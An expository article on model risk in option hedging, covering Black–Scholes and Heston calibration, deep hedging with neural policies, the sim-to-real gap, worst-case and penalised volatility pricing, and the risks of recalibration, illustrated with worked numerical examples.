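# Model risk in option hedging and the limits of recalibrated simulators for learned agents

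## Hedging an option, calibrating a simulator and training a policy in it

An option is a contract whose value depends on the future price of something else, such as a share. Banks and trading firms that sell options protect themselves by buying and selling the share until the contract ends, which traders call hedging. To decide how many shares to hold, they need a mathematical model of how the share price moves, and every such model is wrong in some respect. Model risk is the risk of loss from acting on a wrong model. Option traders have managed it for decades, largely by refitting the model to market prices, as often as every day.

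Some hedgers now let a neural network choose the holding. The network is a policy, a rule that maps the observations so far to an action, and it learns on artificial price paths from a simulator. Robots and stock-control systems can learn in simulators too. In all these cases, a policy that performs well in its simulator may perform badly in the real system. This difference in performance is the sim-to-real gap. The obvious remedy is to refit the simulator and retrain the policy, but how much of the gap this closes depends on what causes it. Hedging is convenient for studying this question because a hedger can write down nearly every term of the problem.

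### What the seller of a call owes

A call option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on a fixed date (the expiry). Suppose a share costs 100 today and a call on it has a strike of 100 and expires in 30 days. If the share ends at 106, the buyer exercises the option and the seller owes the difference, 6. If it ends at 94, the buyer lets the option lapse and the seller owes nothing. The seller collects a premium at the start. An unhedged seller can earn at most this premium, but the possible loss has no upper limit.

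The Black–Scholes model gives both a premium and a hedge. It assumes that the share price moves randomly with constant volatility (the standard deviation of its returns, scaled to a year) and that the seller can trade continuously at no cost. Under these assumptions, the seller can reproduce the option's payoff exactly by continually adjusting a holding of shares, paid for with the premium and some borrowing. The fair premium is therefore the cost of starting that trading. With a volatility of 20% and no interest, the premium in the example is 2.29. The share's price trend (its average rate of growth) does not affect the premium or the hedge.

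Delta is the sensitivity of the option's value to the share price. Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives*, also describes it as the number of shares one should hold to replicate the option. For a call it lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.51, so a seller who holds 0.51 shares gains about as much on the shares as they lose on the option when the share price rises slightly. The hedge has to be adjusted as delta changes. If the share price is 106 with 15 days left, delta has risen to 0.93, and the seller must buy another 0.42 shares at the higher price to stay hedged.

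Gamma measures how fast delta changes with the share price. Here it is 0.07, so a rise of 1 in the share price takes delta from 0.51 to about 0.58. A seller who has not yet adjusted the hedge loses roughly 0.035 if the share price rises or falls by 1. The seller also gains about 0.04 each day as the option loses value with time. The loss and the gain balance on average only if the share's actual volatility is 20%, so an error in the assumed volatility leads to a gain or a loss whose size depends on gamma. Vega measures how much the option's value changes with volatility, which in the example is 0.11 per percentage point.

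### Volatility from prices and from the past

The inputs to the Black–Scholes formula are the date, the share price, the strike, the expiry, the interest rate and the volatility. A trader can look up all of these except the volatility, but can solve the formula for the volatility that matches the option's market price. If the example call sells for 2.40 instead of 2.29, that volatility is 21%, which is called the option's implied volatility. Traders usually quote option prices as implied volatilities.

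If the Black–Scholes assumptions held, every option on a share would have the same implied volatility. But as Lorig explains, implied volatility at a given expiry is typically lowest for strikes near the current share price and higher on both sides. Traders call this pattern the volatility smile. It is strong evidence that the model does not describe the share correctly, but traders still use the model, with a different volatility for each option.

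The Heston model drops the false assumption that volatility is constant. It treats variance, the square of volatility, as a second random process that tends to return to a long-run level. A long-run variance of 0.04 corresponds to a volatility of 20%. Shocks to variance can be negatively correlated with shocks to the share price, so that volatility tends to rise when the share price falls. A user has to choose five numbers: the long-run variance, the speed at which variance returns to it, the size of the fluctuations in variance, the correlation between the two kinds of shock, and today's variance.

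Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output fits data. A hedger can fit them to past returns or to today's option prices. *Asset Pricing in the Presence of Market Microstructure Noise* (2025) sets out both methods for a single model. The historical volatility is the scaled standard deviation of a run of past daily returns. The option-based parameters minimise the relative error between the model's price for a call and the published price, with a separate fit for each strike and expiry. A Heston user would normally fit the five parameters to many options at once and accept that some errors remain.

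The first method measures realised volatility, the volatility of past price moves. The second uses the prices traders will pay for protection over the coming weeks, which reflect both their expectations and a premium for insurance against a crash. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) reports that the distributions implied by option prices often have fatter tails, and are skewed more towards large falls, than those estimated from returns. According to CFA Institute's *How Well Does the Market Predict Volatility* (2024), the VIX, which measures the volatility implied by S&P 500 options over the next 30 days, averaged 19.59% over some 35 years, while the S&P 500's realised volatility over the following 30 days averaged 15.50%. The article interprets the difference of about four percentage points as an insurance premium, and notes that the usual spread did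 not hold when markets were in turmoil.

A simulator that fits today's option prices perfectly may therefore generate share prices that move more than real ones usually do. This is fine for pricing an option consistently with the market, but it may cause errors when a policy trained in the simulator hedges against actual price moves, even if the market has not changed.

Recalibration refits a model's parameters to newer data without changing the model's form. With a Black–Scholes or Heston hedge, the new parameters go straight into the formula for delta, so the hedge changes immediately. A neural network's weights change only when someone runs another optimisation, called retraining, usually in the recalibrated simulator. If a trading desk recalibrates the five parameters of its Heston simulator on Tuesday morning, it still has Monday's policy until it retrains. That policy may respond to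 the new market if its inputs include current implied volatilities, but it responds in the way it learned in the old simulator.

### Deep hedging

The standard method for training such a network comes from Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*. They objected that the usual formulas ignore trading costs, limits on how much one can buy and the seller's appetite for risk, so traders correct the formulas' answers by hand. Deep hedging includes these factors in the problem and searches directly for the best trading rule.

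Everything rests on the profit and loss at expiry:

profit and loss = p₀ + Σₖ δₖ (Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − Z − C

Here p₀ is the premium, δₖ the number of shares that the policy holds from day k to day k + 1, Sₖ the share price on day k, Z the payoff owed to the buyer and C the total cost of trading. The seller's result is the premium plus trading gains, minus the payoff and trading costs. Suppose the seller of the example call buys 0.51 shares on the first day, never adjusts the holding and pays no trading costs. If the share ends at 106, the result is 2.29 + 3.06 − 6 = −0.65, compared with −3.71 without a hedge. If the share ends at 94, the payoff is zero, but the shares have lost 3.06, so the seller loses 0.77. An unhedged seller would have kept the whole premium. A good policy improves on this fixed hedge by adjusting the holding along the way.

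A policy produces a different profit or loss on every path, so training needs a single number to rank distributions of outcomes. Buehler and colleagues use convex risk measures, which give the smallest amount of cash that would make a position acceptable. The measure falls when outcomes improve and drops by 1 when the seller adds 1 in cash. The risk of a mixture of two positions is never higher than the weighted average of their risks.

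Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the most common risk measure in this literature, is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a policy's five largest losses on 100 equally likely paths are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. Its CVaR at the 95% level is their average, 5. A second policy whose five largest losses are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 has a CVaR of 3.4 and ranks ahead, even if it earns less on the other 95 paths. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, call CVaR by another common name, expected shortfall, and note that it is widely used in regulation.

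To train on CVaR one could sort the paths at every step, but there is a neater way to write it. For a loss L and a level α, CVaR is the smallest value, over all numbers w, of

w + E[max(L − w, 0)] / (1 − α)

where E denotes the average over paths. In the example of the first policy, w = 2 gives 2 + (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 9)/100 × 20 = 5, as before. The expression is now an ordinary average with one extra number to optimise, and for a given w only the paths with losses beyond w push the policy to change.

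In each training step, the simulator draws a batch of paths (256 in the original experiments). For each day on a path, the network receives that day's market information and its previous holding, and returns a new holding. The previous holding is an input because the cost of the day's trade depends on it. The computer calculates the profit and loss on every path and the risk over the batch, then uses the chain rule to find how a small change in each network weight would alter that risk. It moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the risk (gradient descent), then repeats the process with a new batch.

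In their main test, Buehler and colleagues hedged a 30-day call in a simulated Heston market with a long-run variance of 0.04. The strike equalled the starting share price of 100. The policy traded the share and a variance swap, which pays out according to realised variance, once a day without transaction costs. The Heston price of the call was 1.69. A network trained on 50% CVaR required a premium of 1.94 to make its risk acceptable, and its results were very close to those of the hedge derived from the Heston equations. At 99% CVaR, the required premium rose to 3.49. With the premium set at 1.69 for both policies, the one trained on 99% CVaR had smaller extreme losses but a larger average hedging error.

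These are good results for the optimiser, but they don't measure model risk, because the fresh paths used to test the policies came from the same Heston simulator as the training paths. The method works with any simulator, as Buehler and colleagues stress, but the policy it produces still depends on the simulator used for training.

Engineers who train a policy in simulation work with the same elements under other names. For example, they use "system identification" to mean fitting a simulator's parameters, such as the friction in a robot's joint, to measurements.

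| Option hedging | Other learned agents |
|---|---|
| Volatility model | Simulator |
| Calibration to returns or option prices | System identification |
| Hedge | Policy |
| Risk of the profit and loss | Training objective |

### Where the gap comes from

A policy may face a market unlike its simulator because the simulator's parameters were estimated from too little data. With normally distributed returns and a true volatility of 20%, an estimate from 30 daily returns has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. At the vega of the example call, an error of that size shifts the premium by about 0.30, or 13%. A year of returns reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of treating the estimate as the true value in the simulator, which lets the policy specialise in a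 value that may be wrong. A common precaution is a randomised simulator, which draws new parameters for each path.

More data will not help if the simulator is misspecified, meaning that its form is wrong in a way no choice of parameters can fix. Real markets jump and reverse sharply, and simulations often smooth out or underrepresent such moves, according to an account of deep hedging research from the University of St. Gallen (2026). A Heston share price cannot jump, so calibrating the model to a market that does can only mean adjusting its other parameters until the prices roughly fit. The choice of form matters even between two textbook models. The example call is worth 2.29 under Black–Scholes with a constant volatility of 20%, but 1.69 in the Heston market above, which has the same starting and long-run volatility.

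The process that generates the data a deployed policy meets can also change over time, which is called drift. Volatility may stay roughly constant for months, a period known as a regime, and then double within a week. Recalibrating to a new regime again runs into the shortage of data, because the regime starts with no history. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* that a longer sample reduces sampling error but includes older observations that may represent the next period less well. Calibrating to option prices avoids part of this problem, because they can change as soon as traders' expectations do, but they also include the insurance premium.

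The last source is the policy's own effect on the market, which most work on deep hedging leaves out. Cherrat and colleagues explicitly assume that the hedger's trades don't affect the market and change only the hedger's holdings and cash. This is nearly true for a small trader in a heavily traded share. A large trader pushes the price up by buying. Buehler and colleagues show how to add this effect to a simulator by shifting the next day's price distribution in proportion to the trade. They consider the real challenge to be the effect of trading one instrument on the prices of the others.

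If a hedger's trades do not move prices, last year's recorded prices would have been the same under any policy. One can therefore replay them against a new policy and, given the trading costs, compute what it would have earned. Mueller and colleagues point out that many inventory, storage and queueing problems are also driven by a process that the policy observes but cannot affect. When a policy does affect its surroundings, the record shows only how they responded to the actions actually taken, and the simulator has to predict how they would respond to other actions.

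## What a hedge loses when its volatility model is wrong

The simplest model error is a wrong volatility. If a seller prices and hedges an option at one volatility while the share moves at another, an exact formula gives the loss. The formula holds even if the actual volatility changes randomly from day to day, but it assumes that the interest rate is zero, the share price moves without jumps, and the seller trades continuously with no transaction costs.

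### The formula for the hedging error

Let s be the volatility the seller assumes and v(t) the share's actual volatility at time t. Let V be the Black–Scholes value of the option at volatility s. The seller collects V as the premium and from then on always holds delta (Δ) shares. If the share price S changes by dS over a short time dt, the shares gain Δ dS. The model value of the option changes by

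dV = Θ dt + Δ dS + ½ Γ (dS)²

where Θ is the rate at which the option's value changes with time alone and Γ is its gamma. The last term appears because delta itself changes while the share price moves. Over many short steps, the squared moves (dS)² add up to the same total as v² S² dt.

Subtract the change in the option's value from the gain on the shares. The terms in Δ dS cancel, so the direction of the share price no longer matters, and the seller is left with −(Θ + ½ v² S² Γ) dt. In the Black–Scholes model, the value an option loses with time exactly offsets the cost of its gamma at the assumed volatility, so Θ = −½ s² S² Γ. At expiry the model value equals the payoff. Adding up all the short steps therefore gives the seller's final result:

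profit and loss = ∫₀ᵀ ½ (s² − v(t)²) S(t)² Γ(t) dt

When gamma is positive, the seller loses money whenever the share moves more than the model assumed. S²Γ, which traders call the cash gamma, determines how much a given error in volatility costs. It is large when the share price is near the strike and small when the price is far from it.

### A three-month call sold too cheaply

Suppose a share costs 100 and a seller writes a three-month call with a strike of 100. The premium is 3.99 at a volatility of 20%, but the share's true volatility turns out to be 25%, which makes the call worth 4.98.

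Gamma starts at 0.040. On the first trading day the seller gains 0.032 as the option loses value with time, but the share's moves cost 0.049 on average, for a net loss of about 0.018. At that rate the loss over 63 trading days would be 1.12. The actual mean loss is 1.00, because the share price tends to move away from the strike, which lowers the cash gamma.

The loss is largest, about 2.24, if the share price stays close to 100 until expiry while still moving at a volatility of 25%. It is close to zero if the price quickly moves far from 100 and stays there. The seller never makes a profit, whatever path the price takes.

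One might hope that a better trading rule would recover some of this money. If the share has no price trend, it can't. The expected gain from holding any number of shares until tomorrow is then zero, provided the seller chooses the number today. Every trading term in the profit and loss has a mean of zero, which leaves the premium minus the expected payoff, or 3.99 − 4.98. This applies to a neural network as much as to a formula (with some limit on the size of its positions). The trading rule affects only the spread of results around the mean:

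| Shares held by the seller | Mean loss | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delta at 20% volatility | 1.00 | about 0.4 |
| Delta at 25% volatility | 1.00 | 0 |
| None | 1.00 | about 7.9 |

A seller who knew the true volatility from the first day could reproduce the payoff exactly, but this would cost 4.98 and the buyer has paid only 3.99. Refitting the volatility after the sale can narrow the spread of the seller's profit and loss but cannot recover the missing premium. If the share price tends to rise, the seller can raise the mean by holding more shares, but this is a bet on the share and has little to do with the option. To change the mean without such a bet, the seller must charge more at the start or trade something else whose price depends on volatility, such as another option.

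### When overestimating volatility is safe

The formula suggests that a seller should assume a volatility that is too high rather than too low. *Robustness of the Black and Scholes Formula* (El Karoui, Jeanblanc-Picqué and Shreve, 1998) proves that this works under certain conditions. In the paper, the true volatility is unknown and random, and the hedger assumes that it is a function of time and the share price. If the assumed volatility is never below the true one and the payoff is convex, the model price is at least the true price and, with probability one, the hedge ends with at least the payoff.

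A payoff is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Calls and puts both have convex payoffs. The proof requires the option's value to be convex before expiry as well, and the doctoral thesis *Pathwise functional calculus and applications to continuous-time finance* (2016) gives a theorem that convexity carries over in this way for models in which volatility depends on time and the share price. Gamma is then never negative, and neither is s² − v², so every contribution to the seller's profit is zero or more. If the volatilities in the example were swapped, so that the seller charged for 25% and the share moved at 20%, the seller would make 1.00 on average and would not lose on any path.

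The assumed volatility has to be high enough at every moment, not just on average. Suppose the seller prices the option at 20% volatility, and the share's actual volatility is 10% for the first half of the three months and 25% for the second half. The average variance corresponds to a volatility of only 19%, and the seller makes 0.19 on average. But if the share price stays near 100, the seller loses about 0.71, because gamma near the strike is largest just before expiry, when volatility in this example is high.

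Jumps also break the guarantee. If the share in the example drops from 100 to 90 just after the sale, before the seller can trade, the seller's shares lose 5.20 while the option's value falls by only 3.28. The seller is down 1.92, almost half the premium. An upward jump also loses money, because the option's value is convex in the share price. *Robustness of Delta Hedging in a Jump-Diffusion Model* (2019) proves a weaker result for shares that can jump. If the assumed volatility and the assumed sensitivity to jumps both exceed the true ones, the hedge covers the payoff on average, though not on every path.

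### Options whose gamma changes sign

For some contracts, neither overestimating nor underestimating volatility is reliably safe for the seller. An up-and-out call pays the same as an ordinary call unless the share price reaches a barrier before expiry, in which case the option is knocked out and pays nothing. If the three-month call has a barrier at 110, it behaves like an ordinary call when the share price is well below the strike. A rise in the price makes a payoff more likely, and gamma is positive. Near the barrier, the option's value levels off and then falls towards zero as the share price rises, and gamma is negative. Higher volatility there mainly makes a knock-out more likely, which benefits the seller.

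In the Black–Scholes model, this contract is worth 1.04 at a volatility of 15%, 0.63 at 20% and 0.39 at 25%. A seller who assumes 25% to be cautious, when the true volatility is 20%, charges 0.39 for a contract worth 0.63 and loses 0.24 on average. Assuming a low volatility doesn't fully protect the seller either, because the seller can still lose on paths that spend most of their time where gamma is positive.

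Schied and Stadje (2007), in *Robustness of delta hedging for path-dependent options in local volatility models*, extended the guarantee to many contracts that depend on the whole price path. Their sufficient condition, directional convexity, requires the payoff to be convex in the share price on each date separately. It also requires that a higher price on one date never reduce what a rise on another date adds to the payoff. A knock-out barrier violates the first requirement because the payoff drops to zero once the price on any date reaches the barrier. Gamma can also change sign in a portfolio of ordinary options if a trader has sold some and bought others. For example, a trader who has sold calls struck at 100 and bought calls struck at 110 loses from extra volatility at some share prices and gains from it at others.

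### Charging for the worst volatility in a band

Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (1995), in *Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities in Markets with Uncertain Volatility*, and Lyons (1995), in *Uncertain volatility and the risk-free synthesis of derivatives*, dealt with changing signs by replacing a single volatility with a range. In their uncertain volatility model, the seller assumes only that volatility stays between σmin and σmax, however it moves within that band. Lyons treats several assets at once and lets the permitted region depend on their prices and on time. Avellaneda and colleagues suggest taking the bounds from extreme values of past or implied volatility, and regard them as a confidence interval for future volatility.

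The seller then looks for the smallest premium that covers the payoff whatever volatility does within the band. With zero interest, this premium solves

∂V/∂t + ½ σ*² S² Γ = 0, with σ* = σmax where Γ ≥ 0 and σ* = σmin where Γ < 0

and V must equal the payoff at expiry. This is the Black–Scholes–Barenblatt equation. It differs from the Black–Scholes equation only in that the volatility depends on the sign of gamma. The hedging-error formula explains the choice. With σ* in place of s, the seller gains ½ (σ*² − v²) S² Γ dt over each short step. Where gamma is positive, σ* is at least v, and where gamma is negative, σ* is at most v, so the product is never negative. The gamma in the equation comes from the worst-case value V itself, so a computer has to find the value and the volatility together, working backwards from expiry.

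Because a call's gamma is positive everywhere, its worst-case price is the Black–Scholes price at σmax. With a band from 10% to 30%, the seller of the three-month call charges 5.98 instead of the 3.99 it would be worth at 20%. If the true volatility is 25%, the seller makes 1.00 on average and never loses. A buyer who wants the same protection can pay at most 1.99, the price at 10%. The gap between the seller's and buyer's prices is 3.99, which happens to equal the whole premium at 20%.

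The protection depends on the upper bound. In *Bounds on European Option Prices under Stochastic Volatility*, Frey and Sin studied models in which volatility has no upper bound, including the Heston model, and proved that the cheapest hedge certain to cover a call in these models is to buy the share, which would cost 100 in the example. When volatility is capped, the cheapest certain hedge in many such models is again the Black–Scholes hedge at the cap. Frey and Sin acknowledge that a trader may not know a cap that volatility will never exceed, and suggest choosing a level that it exceeds only with a given small probability. The hedge then works on all paths where volatility stays below that level.

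The seller can reduce the cost by buying traded options as protection. Avellaneda and Paras (1996), in *Managing the Volatility Risk of Portfolios of Derivative Securities*, compute the worst case for the whole portfolio, including these options, and choose the purchases that minimize the total cost. The gammas of the bought and sold options partly cancel, so the portfolio's value depends less on the unknown volatility.

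In *An Introduction to Option Pricing and the Mathematical Theory of Risk*, Avellaneda (1997) gives an example with a share at 100, an interest rate of 5% and a volatility band from 8% to 24%. A trader sells a 160-day call with a strike of 115 and can buy a 180-day call with a strike of 100 for 5.75. The best protection is to buy 0.302 of these calls for 1.73 and keep 0.24 in reserve for trading the share, a total of 1.97. Covering the worst case with the share alone would cost 2.24, while the Black–Scholes price at 16%, the middle of the band, is 0.75. In this example, using one traded option removes less than a fifth of the surcharge for uncertainty, which is the excess over the Black–Scholes price. Avellaneda notes that using more options would reduce it further.

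### Cont's measure of model uncertainty

In March 1997, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced that its New York derivatives unit had lost $83 million because an internal model overvalued a portfolio of swaps and options on US interest rates. Cont (2006), in *Model Uncertainty and Its Impact on the Pricing of Derivative Instruments*, recalls this case and proposes a way to put a number on such exposure in advance. The trader collects several pricing models, each of which reproduces the market prices of a set of benchmark options to within the gap between buying and selling prices. The model uncertainty of a contract X is the difference between its highest and lowest price in the set Q of these models:

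μ(X) = max E_Q[X] − min E_Q[X]

Here E_Q[X] is the average payoff under one pricing model Q in the set. With infinitely many models, the least upper bound and greatest lower bound replace the maximum and minimum. The result is an amount of money, so a risk manager can compare it with the contract's price.

Fitting one option's price exactly may leave a lot of uncertainty about another's. Suppose a six-month call on the share in the example trades at an implied volatility of 20%, and no three-month call trades. If volatility changes over time in a known way, the six-month price depends only on the average variance over the six months. A model with volatility of 25% for three months and then 13.2% fits this price exactly, and so does one with 15% and then 24.0%. These models value the three-month call at 4.98 and 2.99, so μ is 1.99. If the three-month call starts to trade, its price becomes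 a benchmark and μ shrinks to at most its bid-ask spread.

Cont describes the same ambiguity in real data from 13 June 2001, when the market quoted about 150 options on the DAX, the main German share index. Cont and Ben Hamida's search algorithm found visibly different volatility functions that all fitted these quotes.

The form of a model can matter as much as its parameters. Cont compares a model in which the share price jumps about once a year with a local volatility model, in which the price moves continuously and volatility depends on time and the share price. Both give the same prices for all the benchmark calls. But for a knock-out call with a barrier at 110 and 0.2 years to expiry, the jump model gives a price of 1.63, about 40% less than the local volatility model's 2.73.

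Trading the share leaves μ unchanged, whatever the strategy. Every pricing model in the set treats the share as having no price trend once interest is taken out, so trading it adds nothing to the expected value in any of them. This extends the result of the three-month example to a whole set of models. Static positions in benchmark options can reduce μ, because the market sets their prices and the trader needs no model to value them.

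### Penalties in place of a hard worst case

Guaranteed protection may be too expensive to sell. Herrmann, Muhle-Karbe and Seifried (2016), in *Hedging with Small Uncertainty Aversion*, argue that a dealer who quotes worst-case prices from a wide volatility band will find no customers in a competitive market, but that volatility is more likely to move outside a narrower band. In the three-month example, few buyers would pay 5.98 if a competitor asked 3.99. Lowering the top of the band to 22% cuts the price to 4.39, but the seller then loses 0.60 on average at the true volatility of 25%.

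Herrmann and Muhle-Karbe (2017) also object, in *Model Uncertainty, Recalibration, and the Emergence of Delta-Vega Hedging*, that the worst-case method treats an extreme model in the band exactly like the most plausible one. They say the method corresponds to infinite aversion to both risk and uncertainty. Most trading businesses could not operate that cautiously.

Using a narrower set of models partly addresses the objection. Cont notes that earlier methods for guaranteed hedges often produced price ranges too wide to be useful. He attributes the new measure's tighter ranges to requiring every model to fit the benchmark options. *Uncertain Volatility Models with Stochastic Bounds* (2017) replaces the fixed volatility band with bounds that move randomly over time.

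The alternative is to keep implausible models in the set but give them less weight. Herrmann and colleagues start from a reference model with volatility σ̄ and imagine an opponent who picks the actual volatility to hurt the hedger. The opponent pays a penalty that grows with the squared distance from σ̄. If the opponent raises volatility by a small amount ε, the hedging-error formula gives the seller an extra loss of about σ̄ ε S² Γ per unit of time. The penalty is ε²/(2ψ), where ψ measures the seller's aversion to uncertainty. The opponent does best with ε = ψ σ̄ S² Γ, so the deviation is large only where the cash gamma is large. To first order in ψ, the seller's price becomes

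reference price + (ψ/2) E[∫₀ᵀ (σ̄ S² Γ)² dt]

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate their results with ψ = 0.001. At this value, the surcharge on the three-month call is roughly 1.25, which brings the price to 5.24. A seller who trusts the model would charge 3.99, and one who prices for a volatility cap of 30% would charge 5.98. The surcharge almost disappears if the share price is far from the strike. It also grows with the square of the position, so selling two of these calls requires four times the surcharge for one, compared with twice the surcharge in the uncertain volatility model.

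Cont also uses a penalty, but bases it on market prices. The highest price is the maximum, over all models, of the model's price for the contract minus its pricing error on the benchmark options. A trader can include a realistic model that is hard to calibrate, as long as another model in the set fits the benchmarks. *Robust deep hedging* (2021) addresses parameter uncertainty in the training of neural hedges.

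With penalties, the seller loses the guarantee that made the worst-case price so high. A seller who charges 5.24 covers the average cost at a volatility of 25%, but loses about 0.74 on average if volatility turns out to be 30%. The seller must also choose ψ, which probably can't be estimated from past prices because it expresses how much the seller distrusts the model.

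## What recalibrating a pricing model does to the hedge

Most traders keep a simple model and refit it instead of charging for a whole band of volatilities. Refitting contradicts the model's assumption that volatility is constant. Each day the hedger calculates delta as if that day's volatility will hold until expiry, then replaces the volatility value the next morning.

### A refit one month after the sale

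In the earlier example, the seller sells a three-month call for 3.99 at a volatility of 20% while the share moves at 25%. Suppose the implied volatility of options on the share stays at 20% for a month and then jumps to 25%, and the seller refits the model the same day. If the share is at 100 with two months left, the option's model value rises from 3.26 to 4.07, and the seller books a loss of 0.81 although the share price has not moved. From then on the deltas are correct and the hedge follows the option's value exactly.

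The mean loss over the three months is still 1.00. On average, 0.36 of it comes from hedging in the first month and 0.64 appears at the refit. The 0.64 is below 0.81 because vega is smaller away from the strike, and the share price has usually moved away from it by then. The refit only reduces the standard deviation of the final loss, from about 0.4 to about 0.2.

To offset the loss, the seller needed an option position before the jump. Suppose the seller had also bought six-month calls with a strike of 100 while their implied volatility was still 20%. At the start, 0.71 of these calls match the vega of the call sold. By the end of the month, 0.63 match it, and they gain 0.81 when implied volatility jumps. Buying them a day after the jump would recover nothing, because their price would already reflect the new volatility.

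Traders call this vega hedging. It leaves some risk, because a longer option has less gamma for the same vega. In the example, the vega-hedged position keeps at least half the gamma of the call sold. If the share price stays near 100, the first month costs the seller 0.23 instead of 0.41.

Ignoring future refits can also distort delta. Suppose implied volatility tends to rise by half a point when the share falls by 1. The call's vega at the start is 0.20 per point, so a fall of 1 in the share lowers the option's value by 0.52 directly but raises it by 0.10 through volatility. The seller should then hold about 0.42 shares rather than the model's delta of 0.52. A vega-neutral position largely avoids this error, since small changes in implied volatility no longer affect its value.

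### Why delta-vega hedging can be optimal

If volatility were constant and known, nobody would need a vega hedge. Rebonato writes that such hedging outside the model is "on conceptually rather shaky ground" but universal among traders of complex derivatives. Herrmann and Muhle-Karbe, who quote him, give the practice a consistent justification by starting from a seller who knows that the model may be wrong.

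The seller of an option that does not trade can hedge with the share and one liquid option, whose price gives an implied volatility Σ at every moment. The seller's reference model is Black–Scholes with the current Σ, which amounts to assuming that implied volatility will not change. When Σ does change, the seller recalibrates the model, so recalibration is part of the hedging problem from the start.

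Alternative models can depart from this belief in four ways. The share's actual volatility may differ from Σ, and Σ may have a trend, move with the share price or fluctuate independently of it. As in the earlier work on penalties, an imaginary opponent picks the alternative and pays for departing from the reference model. The seller looks for the hedge that maximises

min over models of E[U(Y_T) + (1/2ψ) ∫₀ᵀ U′(Y_t) |ζ_t − ζ⁰_t|² dt]

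Here Y is the seller's profit and loss, and U is a risk-averse utility function. The four numbers in ζ describe the opponent's model, and ζ⁰ holds their reference values. The parameter ψ again measures aversion to uncertainty. The factor U′ converts the penalty from money into utility.

Herrmann and Muhle-Karbe solve this problem in the limit of small ψ, where the opponent can afford only small departures. Suppose the seller holds φ liquid options and chooses the number of shares so that the total delta is zero. The remaining random part of the profit and loss over a short time is

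(φ × vega of the liquid option − vega of the sold option) × random change in Σ

In the reference model Σ never moves, so every φ works equally well. Once the opponent can make Σ fluctuate, a risk-averse seller makes the bracket zero by setting φ to the ratio of the two vegas. To first order in ψ, the best hedge therefore neutralises both delta and vega, using the latest implied volatility. This holds for any degree of risk aversion and any small ψ. A seller with no aversion to uncertainty would have no reason to trade the liquid option.

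The seller still adds a surcharge proportional to ψ. Its size depends on the differences between the two options in gamma, vanna (the sensitivity of delta to volatility) and volga (the sensitivity of vega to volatility) that remain after the vega hedge. The gamma left over from hedging a three-month call with six-month calls would add to it. If the sold option is a put with the same strike and expiry as the liquid call, all these sensitivities match and the surcharge is zero.

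The theorem assumes that neither the share nor the liquid option has a price trend in any of the models, so holding the liquid option can reduce the spread of results but cannot raise their mean. The six-month calls raised the mean in the three-month example only because the market had underpriced volatility for a month. The theorem also excludes jumps, such as the overnight move in implied volatility from 20% to 25%. It requires volatilities to stay within bounds, however wide, and the liquid option to expire no earlier than the sold one.

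The least realistic assumption is that trading costs nothing. Even the most liquid options have much wider bid-ask spreads than the underlying shares. Herrmann and Muhle-Karbe cite case studies in which rebalancing a delta-vega hedge daily did worse than strategies that leave the option position alone. They recommend trading only when the portfolio has moved far enough from its target.

### Calibration error and recalibration risk

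A Black–Scholes user can hedge the one parameter that changes at recalibration, while a Heston user refits several at once. A model that fits today's prices better may also need larger parameter changes tomorrow. *Quantifying the Model Risk Inherent in the Calibration and Recalibration of Option Pricing Models* (Feng, Rudd and colleagues, 2018) compares the risk from poor fit with the risk from recalibration on a common scale.

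They distinguish four types of model risk. Type 0 is uncertainty about parameters estimated from limited data. Type 1 is calibration error, the failure to fit all of today's option prices. Type 2 is the risk from changing parameters at a refit, and Type 3 is the risk that market prices do not move as the model assumes. Modelling choices can turn one type into another. For example, adding parameters reduces calibration error but leaves more of them to change at the next refit.

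Feng and colleagues measure Types 1 and 2 by relative entropy, which compares two probability distributions Q and P:

D(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[ln(dQ/dP)]

It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Here the distributions are those of the share price at expiry. Let P(old) and P(new) be the model's distributions with the parameters from before and after today's refit, both starting from today's share price. Let Q be a distribution that reproduces today's option prices to within their bid-ask spreads and otherwise stays as close to the model as possible. Then

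calibration error = D(Q ‖ P(new))

recalibration risk = D(P(new) ‖ P(old))

aggregate risk = D(Q ‖ P(old))

For Black–Scholes, a refit from volatility σ₁ to σ₂ with time T to expiry has a recalibration risk of

(σ₂²/σ₁² − 1) [½ + (T/8)(σ₂² − σ₁²)] + ln(σ₁/σ₂)

With two months left, a refit from 20% to 21% scores 0.0025 and one from 20% to 25% scores 0.058. A change five times as large therefore scores about 24 times as high.

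Feng and colleagues applied these measures to daily prices of call options on Apple (2004 to 2008) and Google (2005 to 2008). They refitted the Black–Scholes and Heston models at five frequencies, from daily to quarterly. The averages for Apple at the two extremes were:

| Model and refit | Calibration error | Recalibration risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black–Scholes, daily | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.070 |
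| Black–Scholes, quarterly | 0.084 | 0.001 | 0.085 |
| Heston, daily | 0.008 | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| Heston, quarterly | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.046 |

The first two columns do not necessarily add up to the third. Recalibration risk is zero on days without a refit, which is partly why the quarterly averages are so low.

Compared with refitting quarterly, the longest interval, refitting daily cut average aggregate risk by about a fifth for Apple and a tenth for Google. Refitting daily instead of weekly made almost no difference for either share. Feng and colleagues conclude that frequent refitting shifts risk from one type to another without substantially reducing the total, which is a little too strong for the comparison with quarterly refits.

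The Heston results show how quickly a good fit can deteriorate. With daily refits, the average calibration error for Apple was only 0.008. Aggregate risk, which compares the same day's market with the previous day's parameters, averaged 0.037, not much below the 0.046 for parameters up to a quarter old. It was this high even though the method lets the current variance change freely, since the Heston model treats variance as random. A few bad days account for much of the average, as the median was only 0.005.

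Heston had lower aggregate risk than Black–Scholes on average but higher risk on the worst days. With daily refits, the 99th percentile of aggregate risk on Apple was 0.508 for Heston and 0.474 for Black–Scholes. On Google, it was 0.726 for Heston and 0.705 for Black–Scholes.

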